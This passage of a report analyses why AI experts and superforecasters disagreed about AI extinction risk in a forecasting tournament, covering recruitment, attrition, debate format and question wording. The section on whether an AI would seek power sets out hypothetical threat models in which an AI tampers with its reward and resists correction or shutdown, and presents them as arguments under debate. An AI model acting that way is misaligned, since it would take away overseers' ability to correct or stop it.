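Participants with low forecasts often appealed to history. People had been predicting human-level AI for about 75 years, and it always seemed to be a few decades off. Several teams cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, many of whose predictions for 2019 had failed. Two members of one team objected that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity, was overconfident and had been wrong before. More broadly, the sceptics argued that the people who expect most from a new technology are usually its enthusiasts, and that their forecasts should therefore get less weight.

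The worried side answered that in the previous few years, machine learning had tended to reach milestones earlier than forecasters expected. One team cited a tournament run by the forecasting company Hypermind, in which participants underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks for 2022. The exception was the one benchmark somewhat related to safety, on which they overestimated progress. If that pattern held, AI would become capable sooner than people expected, and making it safe would take longer than they expected.

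Both records were real, but they measured different things. The long one consists mostly of bold statements by individuals about machines that could think like people, and the short one of numerical forecasts about specific tests. The sceptics pointed out that a system could beat every forecast on the tests and still lack general intelligence. Kurzweil's mistakes in 1999 are also weak evidence about what the systems of 2022 could do. FRI's short-run questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run, gave forecasters a way to test the argument, but FRI could score the answers only after the debate had ended.

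The superforecaster who guessed at the sources of disagreement understood why others expected AI to disappoint again. Someone who followed AI through headlines would have seen decades of hype, and it would be unusual for an industry to switch quickly from overstating its progress to understating it. The superforecaster believed the AI industry had made that switch, but never found a way to get the sceptics to look closely enough at the evidence.

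### Whether an AI would seek power

The sceptics argued that even a very capable AI might have no reason to harm people or wish them ill. They suggested that an AI interested in human affairs would rather control people than destroy them, because people are useful. If it wanted energy and raw materials, they argued, it could find far more in space than on Earth, and machines can work there more easily than people.

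On one team, an AI expert set out the opposing case. Developers train some AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for doing well. A sufficiently clever system might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to correct the system or switch it off, and the system would predict this. To protect its reward, it would have to stop them, and that contest could be catastrophic. The team also thought the system might keep taking more of the world's matter for computing, because it would have no way to determine when it had enough reward.

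This argument does not assume that an AI would hate people, so it directly answers the point about ill will. Other participants described harm as a side effect. An AI assigned to prevent corrosion might remove oxygen from the air, and one running vast banks of computers might cool the planet because machines work better in the cold. Rival AI systems might also kill people while fighting each other.

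The argument that an AI could expand into space is harder to answer. Abundant resources there might weaken its motive to use up everything people need. But the AI would still begin on Earth, where people could turn it off, so it would still have a motive to resist shutdown.

In their better reply, the sceptics said they expected developers to build many narrow systems with specific functions and fail-safes, perhaps with some AIs checking others. They saw no reason why a system with a single runaway goal should ever exist. Whether training would produce such goals depended on machines that nobody had yet built, and the participants had no experiment in 2022 that could settle it.

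### How a system could kill everyone

The most common objection to the extinction forecasts was logistical. Participants argued that to bring the population below 5,000, an AI would have to find people in remote places, including about two million in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in tribes with no outside contact. A single isolated tribe could survive even the worst engineered plague. One team compared these groups to raccoons, which humans do not bother to exterminate because raccoons pose no threat. An AI that feared being switched off would have rivals in Washington or Beijing, but little reason to kill villagers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea.

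Sceptics also argued that an AI, however intelligent, could not make a new pathogen without knowledge that comes only from many laboratory experiments, and that it might need help from the people it meant to kill. They raised similar doubts about other possible weapons, such as self-replicating machines and specially designed proteins.

The side-effect scenarios best answer the first objection, because a lack of oxygen would kill people in the jungle without anyone having to find them. On weapons, worried participants said an AGI could develop technologies nobody had yet thought of. They also said it would take only one careless developer to create such a system.

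This exchange persuaded few people because the two sides disagreed about who had to prove what. The sceptics wanted to hear a mechanism that would work, and the other side held that a mind better than ours would find mechanisms we cannot foresee. If that is true, a failure to describe one proves little. But a sceptic can fairly object that the same reply would support almost any prediction about a superior intelligence. More facts about pathogens or remote islands would not have resolved this disagreement.

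Settling the argument about uncontacted tribes would not have closed the gap between the two groups either, because that argument has no bearing on whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. On that question, the AI experts' odds were still more than six times the superforecasters'.

### Whether people would stop it

Karger thought people disagreed less about AI's progress than about whether regulation would intervene and whether the progress would bring danger. Many participants with low forecasts expected people to notice the danger and governments to regulate AI once the risk was clear. One said that the countries where most AI researchers want to live could outlaw the most dangerous kinds of training. Others thought an AI would need to control chip supplies, mines and robot factories before it could do without people, and that the armed forces of several nuclear powers would have time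 to attack it while it was acquiring them.

Their opponents doubted that people would act in time, because companies and countries profit from AI now, while the danger lies in the future and sounds strange enough for many people to dismiss. They expected people to hand over more decisions to AI each year because it was convenient. And if an AI could improve its own design, they argued, each improvement would make the next one easier, so a manageable system might become unmanageable before a government could respond.

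The sharpest exchange was about nuclear weapons. Sceptics said no state would let an AI launch them, because missiles take long enough to arrive that a faster decision brings little benefit, while a misread sensor could start a war by accident. Worried participants replied that armed forces were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected attack, and might adopt AI in the mistaken belief that it would make fewer errors. Both sides agreed that giving an AI this power would be foolish, but disagreed about whether governments would do it anyway. There are past examples of both restraint and recklessness with nuclear weapons, so neither side could settle the question by citing history.

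The groups were similarly divided over safety research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Optimists noted that the subject had become popular, expected breakthroughs, and warned that forecasters tend to overlook the defences people develop once a threat appears. Pessimists said that alignment was falling behind AI's abilities, and that with a powerful enough system there might be few chances to correct a first mistake. The strength of each case depends largely on how fast AI improves. The optimists' case is strong if improvement takes decades, because developers can then learn from failures as engineers usually do, but they may not have that chance if it happens within months.

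### Deferring to Toby Ord, and facts that changed forecasts

Some discussions never reached these questions. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, described experts who said they had based their forecasts on Toby Ord's book. A superforecaster would reply that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the two would go back and forth without making progress.

The superforecaster had a point, since repeating Ord's number adds nothing to the case Ord had already made. Ord was also estimating something different. He gave a 10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe over the following century, which he defined as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and that could happen without human extinction. But an expert who had read the book and found its reasoning sound had some grounds for moving towards its estimate. To advance the argument, one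 of them had to say which step in Ord's reasoning was right or wrong.

The teams' summaries contained similar appeals to authority. One team thought it might be wise to defer somewhat to Kurzweil, to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and to the forecasting website Metaculus, because they had thought so much about when advanced AI would arrive. Another team cited Kurzweil's failed predictions as a reason for doubt. Participants could therefore settle on a forecast by deciding whom to trust, before they began to argue about AI.

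Other exchanges did change forecasts. Karger saw people point out a key fact that a teammate had forgotten, and saw the teammate agree and change a forecast. One expert recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates of risk by mentioning things they had not considered and clearing up misreadings of the questions. The superforecaster who raised an estimate 200-fold after someone mentioned alien invasion had responded to the same kind of correction.

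On AI, that superforecaster's main success was with someone who was mystified by how a machine could ever understand cause and effect. The superforecaster pointed this person to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable. But the superforecaster suspected that this person had other such doubts that never came up. Such corrections also raised some forecasts and lowered others, so they could change many individual answers while the medians stayed far apart.

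## Who took part and how much work they did

After FRI published its report in 2023, participants and readers tried to explain the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters by who had taken part and how much work they had done. Recruitment can explain why the two groups started so far apart. If FRI attracted unusually worried experts, their private first forecasts would have been high, but they could still have lowered them after hearing good objections. Tiredness and poor discussion can explain why the gap lasted, but not why the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5% before any discussion began.

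### Experts with ties to effective altruism

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters told FRI they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many give high priority to preventing human extinction. Forty-four percent of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. Two hundred hours a year is slightly less than four hours a week, so more than half of the experts had averaged less than four hours a week on these causes.

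Part of this imbalance probably came from how FRI recruited people, since it advertised on the movement's online forum, among other places. The notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, linked to a form with questions about applicants' views on existential risk. FRI then screened applicants for expertise, but people who thought the subject was silly had little reason to apply.

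The percentages don't show whether people became worried because they joined the movement or joined because they were already worried. Some experts may have picked up high estimates from friends at meetups, while others may have studied AI, become alarmed and then looked for people who shared their concern. The hours are just as ambiguous, because if the danger is real, people who spend a lot of time on it should end up more worried, and their worry would be a sign of knowledge, not bias.

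To estimate how much of the gap meetup attendance could explain at most, suppose that 42% of the AI experts who answered the extinction question had been to a meetup, and that they gave all the highest forecasts. Removing them would move the experts' median from halfway up the original ranking to about three-tenths of the way up. That would close the final gap completely only if roughly three in ten or more of the AI experts had forecast 0.38% or less. Attendance could quite possibly explain part of the gap, and the movement's ideas could also have influenced experts who never went to a meetup.

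A reader commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* argued that if effective altruists had simply repeated the estimates familiar in their movement, the nuclear experts should have given low estimates of the risk from nuclear war. Toby Ord, whose book was influential among effective altruists, put the existential risk from nuclear war over a century at 0.1%. The nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction alone, a narrower outcome that should have a lower probability. This is only modest evidence against the idea, because there were just 12 nuclear specialists and the 42% figure covers experts in every field.

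Karger told 80,000 Hours that the experts' 6% estimate for extinction from all causes was roughly in line with what earlier academic work had found among experts, while the superforecasters' 1% was at the low end. But people who worry about extinction may be the most likely to answer a researcher's questions about it, so the earlier samples could have overrepresented them too.

### Openness to unorthodox views

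Another reader of FRI's announcement suggested that the difference lay in personality. Forecasting tournaments were already part of superforecasters' lives, so joining another was an ordinary decision. It was much more unusual for a scientist with a full-time job to agree to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world. The experts who agreed might therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader saw some support for this in the dropout rates, since many experts seemed to have had second thoughts.

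Differences in openness would also help explain why the gap lasted, which most explanations based on recruitment do not. Openness is a personality trait, and such traits change little in four months. If openness determines whether someone finds arguments about extinction plausible, hearing more of them may not narrow the gap.

The reader proposed giving every participant a personality test. The experts should score higher on openness than the superforecasters, and the difference should be larger still between people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk. The worried group might also score higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, because people with this tendency may see the world as dangerous in general. That would fit the tournament's finding that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to do so for others.

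Another proposal was to recruit a third group from university staff and doctoral students who did not work on existential risk. They would have about as many other demands on their time as the experts. A survey of the general public would be a poor substitute, because answering a few questions takes no unusual commitment.

The dropout rates only weakly support the theory. People leave a four-month project because of illness, deadlines and boredom, as well as doubts about having joined. The theory also seems to imply that the least open experts would leave first. If openness makes people more worried about AI, the experts who stayed should have been more worried than those who left, yet the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. Persuasion or reassuring news could have outweighed the effect of departures, but the medians are no evidence that the most alarmed experts stayed.

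### People who stayed away

Karger also knew of selection in the opposite direction. He told 80,000 Hours that some experts who were very worried about AI had been too busy to take part, and that some superforecasters who dismissed the risks had declined.

If these people had joined, the groups would probably have started even further apart. Every two additional people with forecasts on the same side of their group's median would have moved it one place in the ranking, up for concerned experts and down for dismissive superforecasters. Karger's reports are anecdotes, and he gave no numbers to compare with the 42% who had attended effective altruism meetups. But they make it unsafe to assume that better recruitment would have reduced the disagreement.

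The superforecasters in the tournament may not have represented all good forecasters either. A commenter on FRI's announcement noted that the blogger Scott Alexander had singled out a few forecasters for strong results in his prediction contests. They included Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, and the website Metaculus, whose estimates of AI risk were both higher than the average superforecaster's. The commenter warned that this was a tiny sample and that several of the forecasters belonged to overlapping communities. Still, these higher estimates weaken the inference that skill at short-run forecasting leads people to low estimates of AI risk.

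Some participants doubted that everyone in the superforecaster group belonged there. One said that FRI had apparently counted him as a superforecaster although he was not one, and another thought the selection had not been very strict. Participants also remembered bizarre answers. One forecaster gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Another estimated that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born. A few such answers hardly affect a median, but they could have made serious participants less willing to learn from their teammates.

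### Who left before the end

The experts' numbers fell by half during the tournament, while most superforecasters stayed.

| | Started | Finished | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 19% |
| Experts | 80 | 39 | 51% |
| Everyone | 169 | 111 | 34% |

Superforecasters slightly outnumbered experts at the start and outnumbered them almost two to one by the end. If the AI specialists left at the same rate as the other experts, about 16 of the 32 finished, or one for every four or five superforecasters. Those specialists would have had to do most of the arguing for their side.

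Attrition, the loss of participants between the first and last stages, can also distort a comparison of medians. Suppose five AI experts begin with forecasts of 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%.

| What happens | Forecasts in the final count | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves or changes a forecast | 1%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 20% | 6% |
| The two most worried experts leave, and the organiser removes their forecasts | 1%, 3%, 6% | 3% |
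| Everyone stays and halves their forecast | 0.5%, 1.5%, 3%, 5%, 10% | 3% |
| The middle expert leaves, the organiser keeps her 6%, and the others halve their forecasts | 0.5%, 1.5%, 5%, 6%, 10% | 5% |

When the two most worried experts leave, the median falls from 6% to 3% even though nobody has changed their mind. The median among the real AI experts fell by the same amount. When everyone halves their forecast, the median also falls to 3%, so these two cases can't be told apart from the medians alone. In the last case, attrition instead hides part of a real change, because the expert who left can no longer revise her forecast.

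FRI seems to have kept the forecasts of at least some people who left. About 160 people's answers went into the figures for extinction from AI, although only 111 people finished the tournament. The superforecasters' median is based on 88 forecasts, so at least 16 of those came from people who dropped out. According to a footnote in the 2025 journal article, the relevant analyses include data from people who left. If the first and final medians cover the same AI experts, departures alone cannot have halved the median, so some experts must have lowered their forecasts. But some forecasts in the final median would then have been months old.

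Comparing the first and last forecasts of the AI experts who finished would settle the matter. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research papers, published *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) in the summer of 2024. Its summary questioned, among other things, whether FRI had adequately considered bias from attrition. The Unjournal later had Anthropic's AI model Claude compare the 2023 report with the journal article. According to the resulting document, *Deep Analysis*, which is unverified, the article discusses attrition less than the report did and adds no formal test for bias. It is therefore still not established that the fall from 6% to 3% holds among the AI experts who stayed.

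The superforecasters' result is less uncertain, because four in five of them finished. Their median forecast fell only from 0.5% to 0.38%. Departures could hide a large shift towards the experts' view only if the people who left had been unusually worried, or if many forecasts in the final median were out of date.

At least one sceptic dropped out, a man who was neither an academic nor a superforecaster and thought FRI might have selected him by accident. He worked hard on his first forecasts but lost interest when nobody in his team, himself included, started a discussion. He was also tired of rewording the same general doubt about existential risk for question after question. To him, about 60 questions on possible disasters, with no argument for taking them seriously, felt a bit like a poll designed to change the respondent's opinion. If many people left for his reasons, the forecasters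 who remained would have been more worried, on average, than those who started.

### Too many questions and too little time

One participant found a note showing that a single first-round forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes. At that rate, 59 questions would take 88 hours, but the minimum commitment was only 36 to 48 hours in total, including discussion and revisions.

One superforecaster recalled that FRI asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. Someone who worked the minimum hours and answered only 15 questions would have had about two and a half to three hours for each over the whole tournament, which is enough time to write a careful forecast and answer a few objections but not to learn machine learning.

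Reading alone could have taken up much of the participants' time. They wrote about five million words, or roughly 30,000 each. At that average, a team of a dozen people would have produced about 360,000 words. One member reading 250 words a minute would need 24 hours to read them all, at least half of the minimum commitment.

The participant who spent 90 minutes on a forecast described gradually losing motivation. Feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. Other people's notes seemed hasty and were tiring to read. The team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and the participant formed no real connection with any of them. The participant would have preferred teams of three to five people, with experts working only on questions in their own fields.

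Another participant said the tournament had felt like a drag at times, but that a sense of obligation, an interest in improving forecasting and the money had kept them going. Someone could finish for those reasons without reconsidering, in the last month, a question about AI they thought was settled.

Participants disagreed about whether more discussion would have helped. The superforecaster who recalled the 15 assigned questions thought the discussions were mostly no longer useful after a couple of weeks, though they went on for nearly three months. He would have dropped most of the questions and concentrated on the few most important disputes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human ability to far beyond it. Another participant found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages. Their accounts may differ because they were on different teams, since each person saw only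 a small part of the tournament.

The format also made it harder to find out why people disagreed. Damien Laird, the participant who had wanted to set up calls, said he had often had conversations in which both people learned something and changed their views, but he wasn't sure he had ever had one in a comment thread. A sceptic can interrupt a conversation as soon as an argument stops making sense to her, but in a thread she may read a thousand words that depend on a premise she rejected at the start, and get an answer to her objection a week later. Laird accepted that calls would have been hard to organise and harder for researchers to analyse. But his biggest open question was how much better the results could have been if participants had had richer ways to work together.

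Another participant thought written comments worked reasonably well when people disagreed about degree, but poorly on AI, where they disagreed about fundamentals. Two people who accept that a pandemic could kill 1% of humanity can compare past outbreaks and adjust their numbers. If one thinks an AI could have goals of its own and the other thinks the idea is confused, they have to agree on what they are talking about before they can compare numbers.

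Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, which is evidence against lack of effort as the main obstacle. It isn't decisive, because the people with the strongest opinions may also have written the most comments. The participant who first suggested that fatigue and weak incentives had prevented convergence later said that other causes were stronger, including a tendency for experts to overrate risks and for superforecasters to underrate them. FRI later tested deeper engagement directly in a debate focused on AI, and its 22 participants also barely converged.

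### What participants knew about AI

The superforecaster who wanted fewer questions thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met. He did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the experts knew more about their subjects than politicians or news commentators did, but that FRI had lacked the money and prestige to attract the best people.

A participant who was much less worried about AI also reported low expertise, but among the people who were worried. He found that most of them had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious criticism of their arguments. Because people on both sides complained of low expertise, the complaint is harder to dismiss as an excuse for losing the argument.

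Neither of them could judge all 32 AI experts, because each had met only some of them. Some teams could easily have had one of the well-published AI researchers FRI recruited while others had none. In its summary, The Unjournal also questioned whether FRI's choice of experts was reasonable. FRI selected people for their publications and work on a subject, but a researcher can have an excellent record in one area of AI without having thought much about whether a future system would resist shutdown.

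Weak knowledge would affect the two sides' arguments differently. A generalist who hears a vague argument for a high risk has no reason to abandon a low estimate. Telling an expert that AI has disappointed people before adds nothing, because everybody in the field already knows it. Both can reasonably keep their forecasts, even if better arguments exist that nobody in their team knew well enough to present.

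As an example from his own side of the argument, the superforecaster said he had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people regarded its recent progress as hype. When he met them in the tournament, he wasn't prepared to explain why he thought they were wrong. People recruited from a community where most members already share a view may know its conclusions well but have little practice defending the assumptions behind them.

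Experts in other fields could not always help. One biology expert said he had followed the other forecasts on AI questions because he had little to contribute. Copying forecasts adds no independent evidence but makes the prevailing view look more popular. On biological catastrophes, his own field, he estimated a higher risk than the superforecasters did but couldn't persuade them, partly because FRI restricted discussion of information that could help someone cause harm.

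Few specialists answered some of the optional questions. Of the 40 people who forecast how much computing power the largest AI experiment would use, 33 were superforecasters, five were experts in other subjects and two were AI experts. Superforecasters usually made up more than 55% of the people answering a question. One superforecaster suspected that this produced mild peer pressure against the AI experts' position. He also thought superforecasters were probably more persuasive, because they had more practice turning general knowledge into probabilities.

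Peer pressure could help explain why the AI experts lowered their forecasts while the superforecasters did not raise theirs, but any such pressure was too weak to bring the groups together. It should have been strongest for an expert who could see a long list of forecasts below 1%, and the experts' median still ended at 3%.

### Anonymity and the Delphi method

In the 2025 article, FRI's researchers reconsidered how much participants should have known about one another. They compared the tournament with the *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts make forecasts without knowing who the others are. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their forecasts, usually over several rounds. They never debate face to face, so nobody can win an argument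 by reputation.

The OTexts chapter *The Delphi method* says two or three rounds are usually enough and warns that experts are more likely to drop out as the number of rounds increases. The XPT had four stages, and half of its experts left. That fits the warning, but its stages also required far more work than a round of revised forecasts.

According to the same chapter, a consensus is satisfactory when the spread of answers shrinks to an acceptable level, even if people still give different numbers. By that standard, a Delphi organiser might have accepted a modest narrowing of the gap on AI, but probably not if the groups' estimates were still eightfold apart.

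*Deep Analysis* quotes the article as saying that the Delphi method heavily inspired the tournament's design, but that FRI departed from it in important ways. Participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and they saw one another's forecasts and explanations earlier than in many Delphi studies. The researchers wrote that this decision "may have been a mistake". People find it easier to change their minds if they have not publicly committed to a position and can do so without looking weak or confused. The researchers suggested that a future tournament could encourage or require anonymous judgments in all four stages.

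This explanation fits the order of the stages. A superforecaster spent the second stage defending a forecast among other superforecasters before she met a team of experts. If she then raised her estimate of AI extinction from 0.4% to 3%, the teammates who had agreed with her would see it. Her first forecast could not have created this problem, because it was private.

But one participant had complained that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. That complaint and FRI's concern can both be right. A username hides a person's job and face, but if it stays the same for months, teammates can remember what its owner said in July and notice a change in September. Participants could therefore feel too little connection to enjoy the work and still have a reputation to protect. A new random name at each stage would remove most of that pressure but make it even harder for people to get to know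 one another.

Anonymity would also hide who has relevant knowledge. A generalist has reason to take an argument about training AI systems more seriously if she knows that its writer trains them. Under strict anonymity, she would have to judge the argument on its content alone, and participants on both sides doubted that their opponents knew enough to do that well. An organiser could reduce the problem by labelling comments with the writer's field but not their name.

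FRI did not run an anonymous version of the tournament for comparison, so nobody can say how much difference anonymity would have made. Greater agreement would not have shown that anonymity made the forecasts better, either. If participants in a Delphi study see that most others gave low numbers, some may move towards those numbers merely because they are common. A useful test would give similar groups the same arguments, show names to only some of the groups, and include questions that resolve soon enough to check the forecasts' accuracy.

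### What the confidence intervals leave out

The Unjournal's summary also criticised FRI's statistics. The 2023 report gives a confidence interval for each group's median, which FRI calculated by *bootstrapping*. A computer draws many new samples from the collected forecasts, each as large as the original, with some forecasts appearing more than once and others not at all. The interval covers the middle 95% of the samples' medians.

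A reader of the announcement found the resulting intervals surprisingly narrow. For extinction from all causes by 2100, the upper end was about twice the lower end for superforecasters, and about five times the lower end for specialists in long-run risk. Other commenters explained that these intervals measure uncertainty about the group's median, not each forecaster's own uncertainty. If 80 people all said 1% and admitted that the true risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 20%, the interval around their median would have zero width.

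Bootstrapping also cannot correct for who signed up. If FRI recruited too many effective altruists, every new sample drawn from its experts would also contain too many. According to *Deep Analysis*, the evaluators objected, among other things, that the intervals did not capture uncertainty properly and that FRI had not estimated how far forecasts depended on one another. The published article kept the same approach but added a data access statement with links to the data, so other researchers can try different methods.

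Karger was cautious about the measured convergence because the forecasts were not independent. This matters much less for the starting gap, because participants made their first forecasts alone. The evidence for the initial disagreement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it narrowed slightly after the debate.

The evaluators also criticised a lack of training, although FRI's advertisement had promised a training module. Whatever training participants received, doing well on ordinary forecasting questions would not have taught them how an AI system might acquire dangerous goals. A short course on machine learning and AI safety before the first stage might have shown whether ignorance of the subject was keeping the groups from agreeing.

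### Familiarity with safety arguments in later studies

Severin Field examined this possibility in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts about their concerns and their knowledge of AI safety ideas. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to do some of the same things to achieve them, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

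This gives some support to the complaint that XPT participants lacked relevant knowledge. An AI expert may know a great deal about building systems but little about the arguments that they could become dangerous, so the people FRI classed as AI experts did not necessarily know the subject in dispute. Field also found that experts tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they might not be able to control. XPT participants were divided in much the same way between those who expected many narrow systems with fail-safes and those who expected systems to resist shutdown.

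But the survey can't show that learning about AI safety makes people more worried. People who already consider the danger remote have little reason to read about it, so their low concern could explain why they are unfamiliar with it. Field's respondents were also AI experts, while the people who gave the lowest forecasts in the XPT were mostly superforecasters. They had months of access to arguments about AI systems resisting shutdown, and their median forecast still fell slightly. If unfamiliarity had been the main reason for their low forecasts, the median should have risen, unless the explanations they read were too poor to teach them much.

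An event at Harvard in March 2026 offers more direct evidence about persuasion, because some participants changed their views. Newcomers became more worried about AI, but no self-described experts did. People without firm opinions could therefore change their minds without four months of debate. The result does not show whether the newcomers' new views were more accurate, or whether the experts did not become more worried because they were stubborn or because they had already considered what they heard. The event also relied on people to describe their own expertise, whereas FRI used publications and work history.

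Like the Harvard newcomers, most superforecasters in the XPT had spent limited time on existential risk (only 11% had spent more than 200 hours on it in the previous year), yet they did not become more worried. They were practised forecasters who had already written down and explained a probability, and they first discussed AI with other superforecasters, most of whom also thought the risk was low. By the time they met the experts, they may still have been new to AI safety but already familiar with the argument.

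## How the wording of a question changes very small probabilities

Explanations based on recruitment, effort or knowledge depend on the assumption that a forecast of 0.38% or 3% measures what the forecaster believes. A survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament gave reason to doubt this. When FRI changed how it asked about extinction, the typical answer fell by a factor of more than half a million.

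### What FRI asked the public

FRI recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them answer a selection of the XPT's questions. They lived mostly in Britain and the United States, according to a post Williams wrote with FRI. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he first wondered whether FRI had learned anything from the tournament, since it could have just asked random people on the internet.

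FRI then went back to the same group with a different method. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including these:

- 1 in 2: a fair coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000: a person dies from lightning at some point in their life
- 1 in 10 million: a random newborn becomes president of the United States

Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after the examples | Size of the fall |
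|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |

A government that multiplied each survey's AI figure by 8 billion lives would get 160 million expected deaths from the first survey and about 270 deaths from the second. Yet the risk from AI hardly changed relative to the risk from all causes: the median for AI was 40% of the all-cause median in the first survey and 50% in the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how the two risks compared, but not of how large either one was.

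### Why the answers fell so far

Asking for percentages may have made the first answers too high. People mostly see percentages for events that could easily go either way, such as elections, and someone who thinks in whole numbers cannot go below 1% without answering zero. Karger suspects that many people who give a low number don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because few everyday events are that rare. He recalled a *New York Times* podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist and then put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 15%.

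But the same public sample, also answering in percentages, gave a median of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for extinction from AI by 2030. So the percentage format didn't stop the typical respondent from giving a tiny number. It may have had more effect on other questions. For extinction from nuclear war, the median was 1% by both 2030 and 2050, as if many people had picked the smallest whole number both times.

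The list of rare events could equally have made the second answers too low. Someone who has just read about lightning deaths and future presidents may assume they are expected to give an answer of about that size. The second answers also look implausibly low next to the tournament's forecasts. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes at about 0.004%, roughly 600 times the public's 1 in 15 million for all causes together. A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so either both groups greatly overestimated natural risks or the public's second answer was too low. Both groups gave their forecasts as percentages, though, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter.

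FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell from these surveys which change mattered more.

| | No list of rare events | List of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as percentages | Median of 2% for AI extinction | Not tested |
| Answers as 1 in X | Not tested | Median of 1 in 30 million |

Two readers of FRI's announcement disagreed about what the missing tests would show. One expected 1-in-X answers to be lower even with few examples, because 0.1% feels like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 feels like a high one, though they are equal. The other thought the examples of rare events had a larger effect than the format, and offered a small bet on it. This reader proposed showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples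 would be the cause.

Some respondents may not have meant their number as a literal estimate. FRI ran a further survey with the lowest examples removed from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Suppose a list ends at 1 in 10 million, and a respondent who thinks AI extinction belongs at the bottom gives that figure. If FRI cuts the list so that it ends at 1 in 300,000, her answer rises 33-fold without any change in what she believes. Karger wasn't sure how to interpret the answers of people who chose the lowest number. He thought they might be badly miscalibrated, or might only be trying to tell FRI that the risk was very low.

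He didn't give the new medians or the share of people who chose the lowest number, so it is hard to know how much of the original fall this habit explains. Most respondents to the earlier survey can't have had it, because if more than half had copied the same example for both questions, the two medians would have been identical, but one was twice the other.

### Whether the format could have created the gap

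Superforecasters and experts both answered in percentages. If that format had multiplied everyone's answer by ten, the experts' median would still have been about eight times the superforecasters'. The format can change the ratio only if it affects one group more than the other:

reported ratio = underlying ratio × (experts' inflation ÷ superforecasters' inflation)

Inflation here means the factor by which the question format raises a group's answers. The tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% could reflect very different underlying beliefs, depending on each group's inflation, which nobody has measured.

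| Superforecasters' inflation | Experts' inflation | Superforecasters' underlying median | Experts' underlying median | Underlying ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 0.038% | 0.3% | 7.9 |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 0.19% | 0.3% | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2-fold | 0.038% | 1.5% | 39 |
| 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 0.00038% | 0.0003% | 0.8 |

The last row comes from an exchange below FRI's announcement. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the team had thought a lot about framing but little about this effect, and that its size had surprised them. The employee expected it to be weaker in the tournament, because most experts had already formed considered views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader agreed, but pointed out that the effect could shrink a great deal and still be enormous. It might,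 for example, be a factor of 10,000 for experts and 1,000 for superforecasters. In that case the experts would really have been slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

If the format alone caused the gap, it must have inflated the experts' answers about eight times as much as the superforecasters'. The forecasts for natural causes are evidence against a general difference like this, because the experts' median was no higher than the superforecasters'. But participants could start from a historical rate for asteroid impacts. Nuclear extinction has no such rate, and the groups' forecasts for it again differed by more than a factor of seven. Either a distortion limited to risks without a track record or an ordinary disagreement about those risks could explain all three results.

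The superforecasters' answers make it less likely that the percentage format distorted their forecasts much. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, entered as 0.0001%, so many of them were willing to go far below 1%. For 2100, their highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, not counting answers of zero. Most AI experts gave answers for 2100 between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, where percentages are less awkward to use.

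A reader commenting on Morris's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023) suspected that people say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because they rarely think about anything that unlikely. This error would mostly affect people with very low estimates, who were more often superforecasters, so correcting it could make the disagreement larger.

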